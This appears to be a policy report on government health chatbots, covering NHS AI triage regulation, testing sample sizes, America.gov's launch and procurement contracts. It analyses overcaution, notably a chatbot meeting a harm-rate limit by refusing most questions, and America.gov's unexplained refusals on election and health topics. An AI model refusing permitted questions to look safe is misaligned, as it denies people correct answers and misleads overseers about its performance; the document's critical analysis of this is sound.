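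Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) are conducting an independent nine-month evaluation of AI triage in general practice that also covers the plans for the NHS App. Their protocol, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, describes the evidence on AI triage at a patient's first contact with the health service as limited. It cites accuracy figures for digital symptom checkers that range from about 48% to 90%. They expect to finish by the end of January 2027, too late to inform the start of the London rollout but more than a year before the national deadline, so NHS England could still act on the findings.

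### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Which law applies also depends on how the intended purpose is worded. British law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to qualify if its developer makes no medical claims, but probably will if somebody adapts or directs it to a medical purpose. A health authority can therefore turn a general-purpose model into a medical device by writing a system prompt that gives it a medical purpose.

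MHRA's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps* draws the line for symptom checkers. A few changes could carry the vaccine chatbot across it:

| What the chatbot does | Likely status under the MHRA guidance |
| --- | --- |
| Gives reference information about measles | Unlikely to be a device |
| Only directs a parent to a GP or A&E | Unlikely to be a device |
| Picks out the conditions that match a child's symptoms | May be a device, normally in Class I |
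| Tells the parent which disease the child probably has | May "allow direct diagnosis", which puts it in Class IIa |

Manufacturers can generally declare for themselves that a Class I device complies, but an outside body has to assess a Class IIa device.

The second row is odd because sending a patient to the wrong service is among the most dangerous errors a triage chatbot can make, yet software that only directs people may fall outside device law. The NHS App tool seems to do more than direct people. HTN reports that its summaries help clinicians with diagnosis and prioritisation, and under the MHRA guidance a claim to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks counts towards direct diagnosis. NHS England's announcement does not give the tool's device class.

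Language models make the boundary hard to maintain because they can offer diagnoses that nobody designed them to give. In February 2026 the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulation on real products, held a workshop on a health coach called Nu. Its maker, Numan, treated Nu as a wellness tool and wanted it to explain users' blood test results. Participants thought that interpreting one person's medical data could bring the product to the boundary. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not a statement of MHRA policy, reports that they also felt "You have this disease" would count as medical advice but "You may have this disease" would not. An authority would be unwise to rely on the word "may", because MHRA guidance warns that even an indicative diagnosis can be enough to cross the boundary when the user is a member of the public.

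A disclaimer offers little protection if other claims about the product contradict it. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, a law firm's summary of rules for AI note-taking tools, explains that such a disclaimer does not narrow the product's intended purpose. A ministry that promised a doctor in every pocket, for example, would contradict its chatbot's disclaimer that "This is not medical advice".

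The rules for AI in healthcare may change. HTN reported that 73% of respondents in research for a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance. Ministers accepted the commission's recommendations in full in October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

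### What the English safety standards require

England also has two clinical safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital trust or a GP practice. Both organisations must assess the risks. The manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and manage risk from design to delivery. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers for evidence in the form of a risk management plan, a hazard log, and a safety case report containing the argument that the system is safe enough.

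A hazard log records how each danger is discovered, evaluated, mitigated and monitored. For a triage tool, one entry might be "patient having a heart attack is sent to a pharmacy". A possible cause is that the patient typed "bad indigestion" and the tool never asked about pain in the arm or jaw. The manufacturer could make that question compulsory, test it on many descriptions of heart attacks and record the risk that remains. Under DCB0160, the practice has to check other things, including who reads the summaries on a Friday evening and what happens when that person is off sick.

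Human review may also weaken as a safeguard. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that people tend to scrutinise a system less once it has been right for a while. If a log relies on "a clinician checks every summary", the practice needs a way to find out whether the clinician still does. Each month, it could slip in a few summaries with known mistakes and count how many the clinician catches.

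The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests. Health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law so that future versions can bind health bodies and IT suppliers, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In focus groups for that review, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers said there were gaps in AI governance and monitoring after launch, and that the means of enforcing compliance were insufficient. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

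### How many clean answers are enough?

To find out how often the finished chatbot gives a harmful answer, the authority has to ask it questions and have clinicians grade the replies, because neither a hazard log nor a list of instructions shows this.

If each answer independently has the same probability *p* of containing a harmful error, the probability that *n* answers contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect test. That rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 answers with no harmful errors, the authority can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such answers.

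One harmful error in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,750 answers, and two raise it to about 6,300. The authority should set the sample size beforehand. If it repairs the chatbot after a failure, it needs new questions for the retest, because a clean result on the old ones proves little once the engineers have seen them.

A clinician who spends five minutes on each reply needs 250 hours to grade 3,000 of them. A national service can afford that, but the result gives only modest assurance. If each of the 200,000 patients in the first stage of the NHS rollout used the triage tool once, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 200 harmful errors.

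The same formula applies to published results. In GOV.UK Chat's pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response. If those attempts were independent tests, they would show that fewer than about 1 in 170 get through. But people who attack chatbots learn from each other's failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

The calculation also requires the test questions to be a random sample of what real users will ask, including misspelled and half-finished messages. Questions written by staff tend to be clearer than that. A ready-made exam such as PubHealthBench, which tests models on British public health guidance, can help an authority choose a model, but its questions don't come from the service's own users. The questions must also be independent of each other. Asking 300 questions in ten wordings each gives fewer than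 3,000 independent tests, because a chatbot that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

Even a perfect random sample gives little information about rare cases. If 1% of messages describe an emergency, 3,000 questions will contain about 30 of them, and 30 answers with no harmful errors are still consistent with an error rate of almost 10% in emergencies. The authority therefore needs a separate, much larger set of emergencies, and a separate set for each language. It also needs to know how many harmful errors its graders miss. If they notice only four in five, finding none in 3,000 answers supports a claim that the harmful error rate is at most 1 in 800.

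### The price of refusing

A chatbot can easily pass any such test by refusing most of the questions. Suppose it receives 10,000 questions that it is meant to answer, and its engineers can make it refuse those where its confidence scores are lowest. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Refused | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 0 | 400 | 9,600 |
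| Refuse the least confident 10% | 1,000 | 150 | 8,850 |
| Refuse the least confident 30% | 3,000 | 50 | 6,950 |

The first step looks worthwhile. It prevents 250 wrong answers but denies 750 people a correct one, or three for each error prevented. The second step prevents only 100 more errors and denies another 1,900 people a correct answer, or 19 for each error prevented. Whether that is justified depends on how harmful the errors are and where the refused users go next. As with the cut-off in triage, someone in the health authority should make that choice openly.

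A refusal looks safe in the test results because nobody records what happens afterwards. A parent who is refused may phone a nurse and get a better answer, but may also give up or ask a commercial chatbot. Participants in the MHRA workshop also noted that strong guardrails on a regulated product may drive people to general-purpose models that have none. Refusals may be more common for people who write unclearly or in a second language, because a chatbot is most likely to have trouble interpreting their messages.

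GOV.UK Chat's team saw that people were getting no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so it had the chatbot ask what they meant. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, it gives a partial answer and points to the closest page. Both techniques also suit health chatbots, but a parent whose child is struggling to breathe should get the emergency number before any clarifying question.

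If the specification only sets a maximum rate of harmful errors, a chatbot can meet it by refusing most questions. An authority can prevent this by also setting a minimum share of permitted questions that the chatbot must answer. Both limits should apply to each language separately. The authority could also phone a sample of the people the chatbot turned away and ask whether they found help.

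## Whose values do the answers carry?

Clinicians who grade a chatbot's answers need a standard to compare them with. The choice of standard hardly matters for most questions, such as how to treat a sprained ankle, because the official page, the medical evidence and nearly all of the public agree. But if a parent asks a US federal chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, graders using different standards could disagree about whether the reply should pass.

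### Who can change an answer

The developer has the earliest influence, because its training shapes what the model states plainly, hedges or declines to discuss. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, the family of models behind GOV.UK Chat. Both documents cover how far a model should follow instructions from the organisation that deploys it. A health agency that rents a model gets the developer's choices with it, whether or not anyone at the agency has read these documents.

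A developer's update can noticeably change a chatbot's health answers. In *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, Washington and Yilma describe a small test at KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Yilma asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about the same 11 false claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. In the first round, ChatGPT's reply left open whether ivermectin, a drug against parasites, works for COVID-19. By 2024, ChatGPT labelled more of the claims false. The test covered only one person's conversations, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

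Developers also differ from one another. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, ten on each of five subjects including vaccines and cancer, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers "problematic", and Grok had the largest share of "highly problematic" ones, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. The result is a poor guide to how a current version of Grok behaves when an operator confines it to government documents, because the researchers tested consumer products and the models are now old.

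When a chatbot answers from retrieved documents, the agency that writes them influences the answers more directly than the developer does. An edit to one web page can change every later answer on that subject. Changes to government websites reach America.gov immediately, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *特朗普推出AI政府门户America.gov，签署行政令要求各机构90天内整合接入*. Other officials, who may work for a different agency, write the system prompt and choose the guardrails.

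Politicians can influence all of these people. They appoint agency heads and can order them to rewrite guidance, and they can set conditions in developers' contracts, such as the federal terms on "unbiased AI".

### America.gov's first two days

The National Design Studio, which President Trump created in August 2025 under Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, developed America.gov. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, runs the site, according to *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* (Kniep, 2026). The chatbot draws on about 29,000 federal websites and links its answers to the source pages. People can also upload an official letter and get an explanation in plain English.

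The site promised answers only from official sources, and when it opened on 29 September 2026, those sources repeatedly contradicted the president. The table combines observations by Legum on grocery prices, The Straits Times on election fraud and Lotz on who won the 2020 election.

| When | Question | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | No, with official price data |
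| 29 September, afternoon | The same | Refusal |
| 29 September, evening | Questions of this kind | Answers again |
| 29 September | Was there widespread fraud in the 2020 election? | Federal assessments found none large enough to change the outcome |
| 30 September | The same | Refusal to analyse past elections |
| 30 September, morning | Who won in 2020? | Refusals for some Axios staff, "Biden" for others |
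| 30 September, late afternoon | The same | Biden |

Health answers followed the same pattern on the first day. Trump had said in August that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for its children. Legum reported that the chatbot replied that no such requirement exists, that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also contradicted his claim that Americans now pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs.

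Nobody has established why the replies changed, although the subheading of Legum's article describes the chatbot as "censored". GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. When Lotz asked the chatbot, it declined to share its internal instructions.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Axios several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to the model's threshold for political content that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. The site can store a reply for up to two hours and show it again, so some users may have seen old replies. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed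 that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails might also be pushing output towards what the president or his party wants.

The scattered reports can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the chatbot refused a question half the time at random. Five people who asked it independently would all get answers only about 3% of the time, so five answers on Tuesday followed by a run of refusals on Wednesday would suggest that somebody had changed something. But if the five asked within two hours, they might all have read the same stored reply, and their five answers would count as one. A proper test would ask the chatbot the same question fifty times a day from one place with stored replies switched off, which only the operator can do.

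On 30 September, while the chatbot was refusing questions about elections, it still rejected the president's claim that inflation under his predecessor was the worst ever. This is evidence against a general rule protecting the president. If somebody did add a restriction, it probably covered a topic rather than every statement that embarrassed him.

A topic restriction would still be a serious matter for health. The refusal Lotz received on Wednesday morning classed election results as "political commentary", although the government certifies and publishes them. Vaccines, abortion and fluoride in drinking water are politically contested too. A guardrail that blocks whatever sounds political could withhold medical facts, and a parent would take the refusal to mean that the government has no settled answer.

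### The order to connect, and the privacy notice

On launch day, Trump also signed Executive Order 14432, which requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). The order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and national security. 鲍 reported that agencies have 90 days to connect. But Kniep and a section-by-section blog post on the order, Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), both describe the 90 days as the budget office's deadline for telling agencies how to connect. On that reading, the instructions are due in late December 2026.

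The next version, planned for early 2027, should let people complete tasks such as enrolling in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. With the user's permission, the site would collect records from Medicare, Social Security and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Kniep notes that the order requires telephone, postal and walk-in services to continue. This gives people who distrust the chatbot's answers an alternative, though queues could grow even if the services formally continue.

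At launch, users did not have to sign in. According to Bureaucracy Times, the privacy page promises no web tracking and no saved conversations. 鲍 reports a further promise that the AI providers will not keep questions or answers. As a limited exception, the site can store replies for up to two hours. The White House did not explain further how its contracts protect users' information.

The order makes Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, the way to authenticate users on America.gov, but it rules out a central system of records about the American people. Bureaucracy Times points out that a shared identity service differs from a central store of records, because each agency can keep its own records while one credential opens them all. The order doesn't cover what logs that credential would leave. Signing in affects what people will dare to ask. A woman might type a question about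 abortion into an anonymous search box but not ask it on a page where she has just signed in to manage her insurance, even if the site keeps the two functions separate.

In the order, the government also promises that AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. After the first two days, the public still did not know which instructions the chatbot was following, so the government has not yet fully kept its promise of transparency.

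### When the official page moves away from the evidence

On the day America.gov opened, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again movement that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny". According to Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, Kennedy claimed that AI can offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He added that it might contradict an official who recommends a vaccine to protect someone's grandmother. In his view, people could check their doctors' advice for themselves, and officials could no longer simply tell them to trust the experts.

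Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, responded in an interview with the Associated Press that Kennedy misunderstands the technology (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*). He said AI collects what is in the medical literature, so a patient who consults it is still getting medical expertise. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but expected it mostly to reinforce what doctors recommend. Kennedy's department replied that Emanuel had described "one narrow use". Kennedy's spokeswoman said he wants people to use AI to understand their own health data, compare it with the evidence and decide with their doctors.

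Both sides were talking about AI that draws on the whole medical literature. America.gov draws on government websites, and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Emanuel's reassurance doesn't apply if those agencies publish something the literature doesn't support. Kennedy's hope of escaping official control doesn't fit this chatbot either, because officials write the pages it uses.

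Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, as a worried member of the public might, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. A test of that size can show that a certain kind of error occurs, but not how often. Even a perfect score on 37 randomly chosen questions would have been compatible with an error rate of nearly 8%, by the same calculation used to decide how large a pre-launch test should be.

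The subject of autism shows why such a test is difficult. *Clown Show* (2025), a scathing article in the technology publication Techdirt, reported that the CDC changed its website in November 2025 to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. No discovery explains the change. Nine months later, Kennedy's closed-door research had yet to produce evidence of a link, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). By then the president had publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, and the administration was carrying out his August order on childhood vaccines. That month, the fact-check *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) also identified false, misleading or baseless claims in an interview in which Kennedy discussed autism and vaccination.

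A chatbot that retrieves the changed page and summarises it accurately would mislead the parent, and its engineers would find nothing broken.

### Three standards for a correct answer

Three standards that usually give the same result give different results for the parent's question. In the table, "official page" means the CDC's page as it stood after the change.

| Standard | Reply to "Do vaccines cause autism?" | What a grader compares it with |
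| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity to official guidance | They may | The agency's page |
| Agreement with the scientific evidence | No, research has not found that they do | Studies and systematic reviews |
| Acceptability to a divided public | People disagree, so talk to your doctor | Ratings by users with different views |

**Following the government.** Somebody has to decide what a state chatbot tells people, and the democratic argument for following official guidance is that this should be someone the public can hold to account. Voters can remove a president and legislators can question a health secretary, but nobody voted for the engineers at Google or the reviewers at a contractor. If they are allowed to overrule the CDC because they think a page is wrong, their successors could overrule a page that is right. Kennedy's position also has support. Half of American adults viewed him favourably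 in an August 2026 poll (Simpson, 2026, *New poll on vaccines and autism*). Following official guidance also lets testers easily check an answer against a page, and patients hear the same advice from the chatbot as from the public clinic.

This argument is strong for decisions and weak for facts. An election gives a government authority to decide which vaccines to buy and which to recommend. It can't settle whether a vaccine causes autism, because the answer was the same before the vote. Voters also need accurate information to judge how a policy has turned out. If the government supplies that information and may bend it, the accountability on which the argument rests gets weaker. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights makes no exception for elected governments when it bars states from intentionally misrepresenting health information. (In the United States, the bar is an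 argument and not a binding rule.)

"The government" may not have a single position anyway, as the dispute over hepatitis B showed.

**Following the evidence.** TechTarget quoted Brian Castrucci, who leads the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, as saying "Science should not be a point of view." He accepted that decision makers will disagree about policy, but thought they should start from the same facts. Following the evidence also serves the parent's interest. She came to the chatbot to find out about her child, and measles will be as dangerous to the child whichever party is in office.

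Before evidence can support an answer, someone has to choose the studies, judge their quality and decide when enough of them agree. If the model does this alone, its developer in effect takes on the role of health authority, and ChatGPT's early caution about ivermectin shows that models can misjudge a question that experts consider settled. A recommendation also contains a value judgment, such as how much inconvenience a family should accept to avoid a small risk to its baby.

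An instruction to "follow the science" is therefore incomplete unless it names the body whose interpretation of the science counts. That body also needs protection from people who might want a different interpretation. None of this supports the claim about autism, which the research clearly contradicts.

**Serving a divided public.** A chatbot can't protect people who refuse to use it. In the August poll, 68% of American adults rejected a link between vaccines and autism, while the other 32% believed in one or were unsure, and doubt had grown since 2021. If the chatbot's first sentence sounds like propaganda to that 32%, they may stop reading. The state also owes equal respect to residents who disagree with it. People with the same facts make different decisions about questions such as whether to have prenatal screening or how long to continue treatment at the end of life, and a government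 chatbot should not declare one of those decisions correct.

But this standard leads to false balance when it is applied to facts. The audit of the five consumer chatbots criticised this kind of hedging between scientific and unscientific claims. A parent who reads "people disagree" will reasonably conclude that experts are split. A refusal is the least objectionable reply of all, so an operator who rewards acceptability is likely to get more of the refusals that America.gov's users saw on the second day.

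The three standards therefore suit different sentences within one answer. The grader should check statements about what vaccines do to the body against the evidence. The grader should check statements about what the government recommends, pays for or requires against the official text in force, even if the grader dislikes the policy. Where the decision remains the parent's own, the grader should check that people with different values would recognise their options as fairly described. A reply to the parent might begin: "Research has not found that vaccines cause autism. The CDC changed its website in November 2025 to suggest that they may." It could then list the vaccines the government currently recommends and explain which of them she may decline.

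An agency would find it very hard to approve the second of those sentences, because it tells the public that the agency's own page departs from the research. Leaving it out would be easier, but the parent may well find the CDC page herself and wonder which of the two to believe.

Getting this wrong may also do more harm than it would on an ordinary website. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that people may place more trust in conversational AI, and that attributing false claims to authoritative sources can make people more willing to share them. A government chatbot is both conversational and an official source. Nobody has tested that combination in an official health service, so the size of the effect is unknown.

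### Who should write the rules?

Few ministers will choose to let their own chatbot correct them, so protection has to come from how the system is set up. Each available remedy acts on a different layer of that system.

If America.gov had published its system prompt and a dated history of changes, reporters could have seen within minutes whether somebody had added a line about elections. Publication would also discourage officials from writing instructions they would be embarrassed to defend, such as one to play down a side effect. Operators object that the text would help people trick the chatbot. That is a fair reason to withhold a few details, such as the exact phrases that trigger a block, but hardly a reason to hide an instruction about how to describe vaccines.

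Publication would not have fully settled the America.gov case, because a change in another layer could produce the same refusals. A useful change log would therefore also cover the model version, the guardrails and the source corpus.

An independent board of clinicians and statisticians could decide which documents the chatbot uses to answer health questions, replacing the automatic link between agency websites and America.gov. The board could keep a list of sensitive topics. When an agency changed a page on one of them, the chatbot would keep using the old version until the board had reviewed the new one and published its reasons. Under this arrangement, the board would have asked the CDC in November 2025 for the studies behind the change to its autism page.

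The delay is a drawback. If a manufacturer recalls a contaminated medicine, the new page has to reach users within hours, so the board would need a faster process for emergencies. An agency could abuse that process by calling every change urgent. The board could limit this by reviewing emergency changes within a few days and reversing those that the evidence does not support.

Formal independence may also not last. Under Kennedy, the CDC bypassed its own expert committee on vaccines, and a federal vaccine panel included Robert Malone, a researcher who has questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines. A government that can replace a whole board at once controls it. Fixed, staggered terms and appointments by several institutions would slow a government's attempt to take control. They would also protect a bad board from a government with good reasons to replace it, which is the strongest democratic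 objection to them.

**Showing disagreement.** According to its own description, America.gov turns "29,000 websites into one" (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). This is convenient for someone replacing a Social Security card, but on a disputed health question, one blended answer hides differences between official websites that a person could see by reading them separately.

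Official bodies in the United States disagree on some health advice. In January 2026, West Coast states pushed back against the CDC's new guidance on childhood vaccines, according to a KFF Health News headline listed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. A parent in one of those states could reasonably want to see both sets of advice, with dates and a sentence on why they differ. A chatbot that holds only federal documents can't show her the state's position.

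The operator needs a rule for which disagreements to show, or every dissenting website will have a claim to be included. One workable test is whether the dissenting body has a legal duty to protect the public's health and has published its evidence. A state health department would usually pass this test, but a celebrity's podcast would not. Even when a body passes, the reply should show how much evidence supports each side. If one agency disagrees with nearly all the research, presenting the two positions as equal would recreate the false balance.

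Some choices about how a chatbot answers are not for experts to make. These include how many needless hospital visits are acceptable for a triage chatbot to catch one more emergency, and whether a reply about a vaccine should open with the recommendation or with the parent's right to decline. A panel of residents, chosen by lot and given time to question specialists, could decide such questions with more legitimacy than an engineer and more thought than people answering a quick opinion poll. The panel should not vote on whether vaccines cause autism, because that is a factual question that a vote can't settle.

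A small random panel can easily miss a small group. If speakers of a minority language make up 2% of the population, a panel of 50 people picked at random will include none of them 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups count, and one speaker of a language can't represent all of them. The health authority should also commit beforehand to follow the panel's decision or publish its reasons for refusing, because otherwise it could keep holding panels until one agrees with it.

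**Publicly drafted rules.** An authority could also publish its draft rules for the chatbot, invite comments and answer the main objections in writing. This reaches more people than a panel and leaves a record that a court or journalist can use later. But the people who comment are rarely typical. Companies and campaign groups have staff to write comments, and a parent with a newborn does not, so officials should judge comments by their arguments rather than their number.

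The case for drafting the rules in public is stronger because companies have other ways to reach officials. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors of the summit where Kennedy praised AI. Sponsors paid up to $300,000, and many received speaking slots on panels with senior health officials, Perrone reported. Malone, though an ally of the movement, called it "classic pay-to-play". Glenn Cohen, a bioethicist at Harvard Law School, was surprised that Kennedy, who is so suspicious of the food industry, did not see that AI companies' incentives might also diverge from the public good. None of this shows that a sponsor changed any chatbot's answers, but a public draft would at least let outsiders compare the rules before and after such meetings.

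**Building variety into the model.** Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to make a model reflect the values of many people instead of an average. Some forms of it suit a state chatbot much better than others. A model can set out the range of reasonable views in one reply, which works well for a question about prenatal screening. It can adapt to the values a user states, for example by explaining which vaccines contain pork gelatine to someone who avoids pork. Or it can give each view as often as the population holds it. A chatbot that did this with the August poll would reflect American opinion accurately, but it would tell 32 of every 100 parents, at random, that vaccines cause autism or that the matter is uncertain, which is indefensible as health advice.

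A chatbot that adapts to its users may also distort the evidence. If it learns that a mother distrusts the CDC, it could explain the evidence through sources she trusts, or it could soften the evidence until she is comfortable. Testers can tell the two apart by giving the chatbot the same question from users with different stated beliefs and comparing the replies. The examples, order and tone may vary, but the stated risks of disease and side effects should be the same for everyone.

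## How do governments buy these systems, and what do the contracts settle?

An agency may need the supplier's permission to publish its chatbot's system prompt or to ask the chatbot the same question fifty times a day. If it doesn't secure that permission in the contract, it has to ask later, when the chatbot is already answering the public and moving to another supplier would be slow and expensive.

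### Routes to a chatbot

| Route | How it works | Typical scrutiny before launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open tender | The agency publishes its requirements and suppliers compete | Usually the most, because losing bidders can challenge the award |
| Framework agreement | A central buyer agrees terms with many suppliers, and agencies place orders under them | The central buyer checks the supplier and the general terms, but often not the particular chatbot |
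| Free or cut-price trial | A supplier charges little or nothing for a limited time | Often light, because the price may be too low to trigger a tender |
| Partnership with a developer | The agency and the company design the service together | Depends on an agreement that may stay unpublished |
| In-house service on a bought model | Government engineers build everything around the model | Purchasing rules cover the model, and internal review covers the rest |
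| Donor funding | A foundation or foreign government pays | The donor sets conditions, and the national legislature may never debate the spending |

Low prices can reduce scrutiny, although a wrong dose from a free chatbot is just as dangerous. In the United States, GSA negotiates discounts for federal agencies through its OneGov programme. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a deal for cheaper software licences and pilots until 30 September 2028. An agency that accepts such an offer needs to know the full price before the public depends on the service. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lists no-cost contracts among the arrangements that fall outside the main federal purchasing rules.

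### The US rules now in force

Federal buyers work under two memoranda from the White House budget office and a new contract clause from GSA. The first, M-25-22, is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). According to Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance*, it covers a purchase from the first review of its risks to the end of the contract, including performance monitoring, intellectual property and protection against dependence on one supplier.

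The second, M-26-04, implements Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

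Agencies must write both principles into new contracts for language models and, where feasible, add them to existing ones. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

GSA's clause became mandatory for its new contracts on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots and overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers decide whether to use it in existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). America.gov opened three weeks before the clause became mandatory, and the government had not disclosed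 the contract arrangements for it (鲍), so outsiders can't tell whether the clause applies.

The clause binds GSA's own contracting staff, so a health agency that orders through a GSA framework may get the clause's protections automatically. An agency that runs its own tender would have to write them into its contract.

### Who controls the system afterwards?

According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the chatbot as configured for its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the model alone would miss the source corpus, the system prompt and the guardrails. The contractor must also supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which model handled a question and which sources the system retrieved. At America.gov, such records could have shown whether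 Gemini or Grok refused a question. The records exist only if the system keeps them, and according to the clause, they do not faithfully explain the model's reasoning.

Contracts need explicit terms for users' conversations with a chatbot. GSA's June 2026 draft gave the government ownership of its data and barred contractors from training models on it, according to PubKGroup. Alston & Bird describes that data as whatever the government submits to the model and whatever the model generates. Users write their own messages, even though these reach the model through a government service, so a health agency would do well to name them in the contract. Government ownership stops a developer from reusing those messages, but it doesn't help users who are worried about the government itself.

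For every language model, M-26-04 requires agencies to request the acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a channel for complaints about biased output. Agencies may also ask for the supplier's system prompts, the kinds of output its filters block and the results of its bias tests, and the memorandum suggests that public-facing chatbots may warrant this. An agency that buys through a reseller may get less, because the developer has to cooperate. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish any of this material, and if the contract treats the prompt as a trade secret, the agency may be unable to publish it.

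The clause also sets deadlines for reporting problems, such as 72 hours for a contractor to report a material violation. But reporting a wrong answer does not fix it. An agency might require its staff to remove withdrawn guidance within four hours, while the supplier refreshes its copy of the agency's pages only once a night. If staff delete a page at nine in the morning, the chatbot may quote it all day. The contract therefore has to hold the supplier to the same four-hour deadline.

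Will reported that when GSA terminates an order for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value for decommissioning costs. On a $2 million order, that is at most $500,000. The cap does not determine who pays when a patient follows a harmful answer. Contracts usually settle that with an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. It seems fair for each side to pay for faults in the layers of the system it controls, but without good logs neither could prove which layer failed.

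When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including backups and the lists of numbers used for retrieval, and document the deletion. Before then, the agency needs its own copy of anything a patient might later request or a court might need. A contract can also end suddenly. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the government had a "very public breakup" with Anthropic before GSA released an early draft of the clause. A health agency that has already tested a second model could keep its chatbot running through such a dispute.

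### A model replaced overnight

Suppose a state's vaccine chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day. On Monday night the supplier replaces the model. The agency has changed nothing, but on Tuesday the chatbot refuses 8% of the questions it is meant to answer, up from 4%, and makes harmful errors in 3 of every 1,000 answers, up from 1.

Without a change-notice clause, the agency has to detect the change itself. If it runs 500 test questions every night, it will probably see about 40 refusals instead of the usual 20. Harmful errors are much harder to catch. Even at the new rate, a nightly test will contain no harmful errors 22% of the time (0.997^500 ≈ 0.22). A single error would be weak evidence of a change, because the old model produced at least one in 39% of such tests.

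Staff could ask the supplier what happened, but the supplier might not have to tell them, since commercial terms often let a supplier update its product at will. Staff could add guardrails or take the chatbot offline, but they could not bring back the old model.

| | No change-notice clause | GSA's clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the switch | No warning | The contractor makes reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one |
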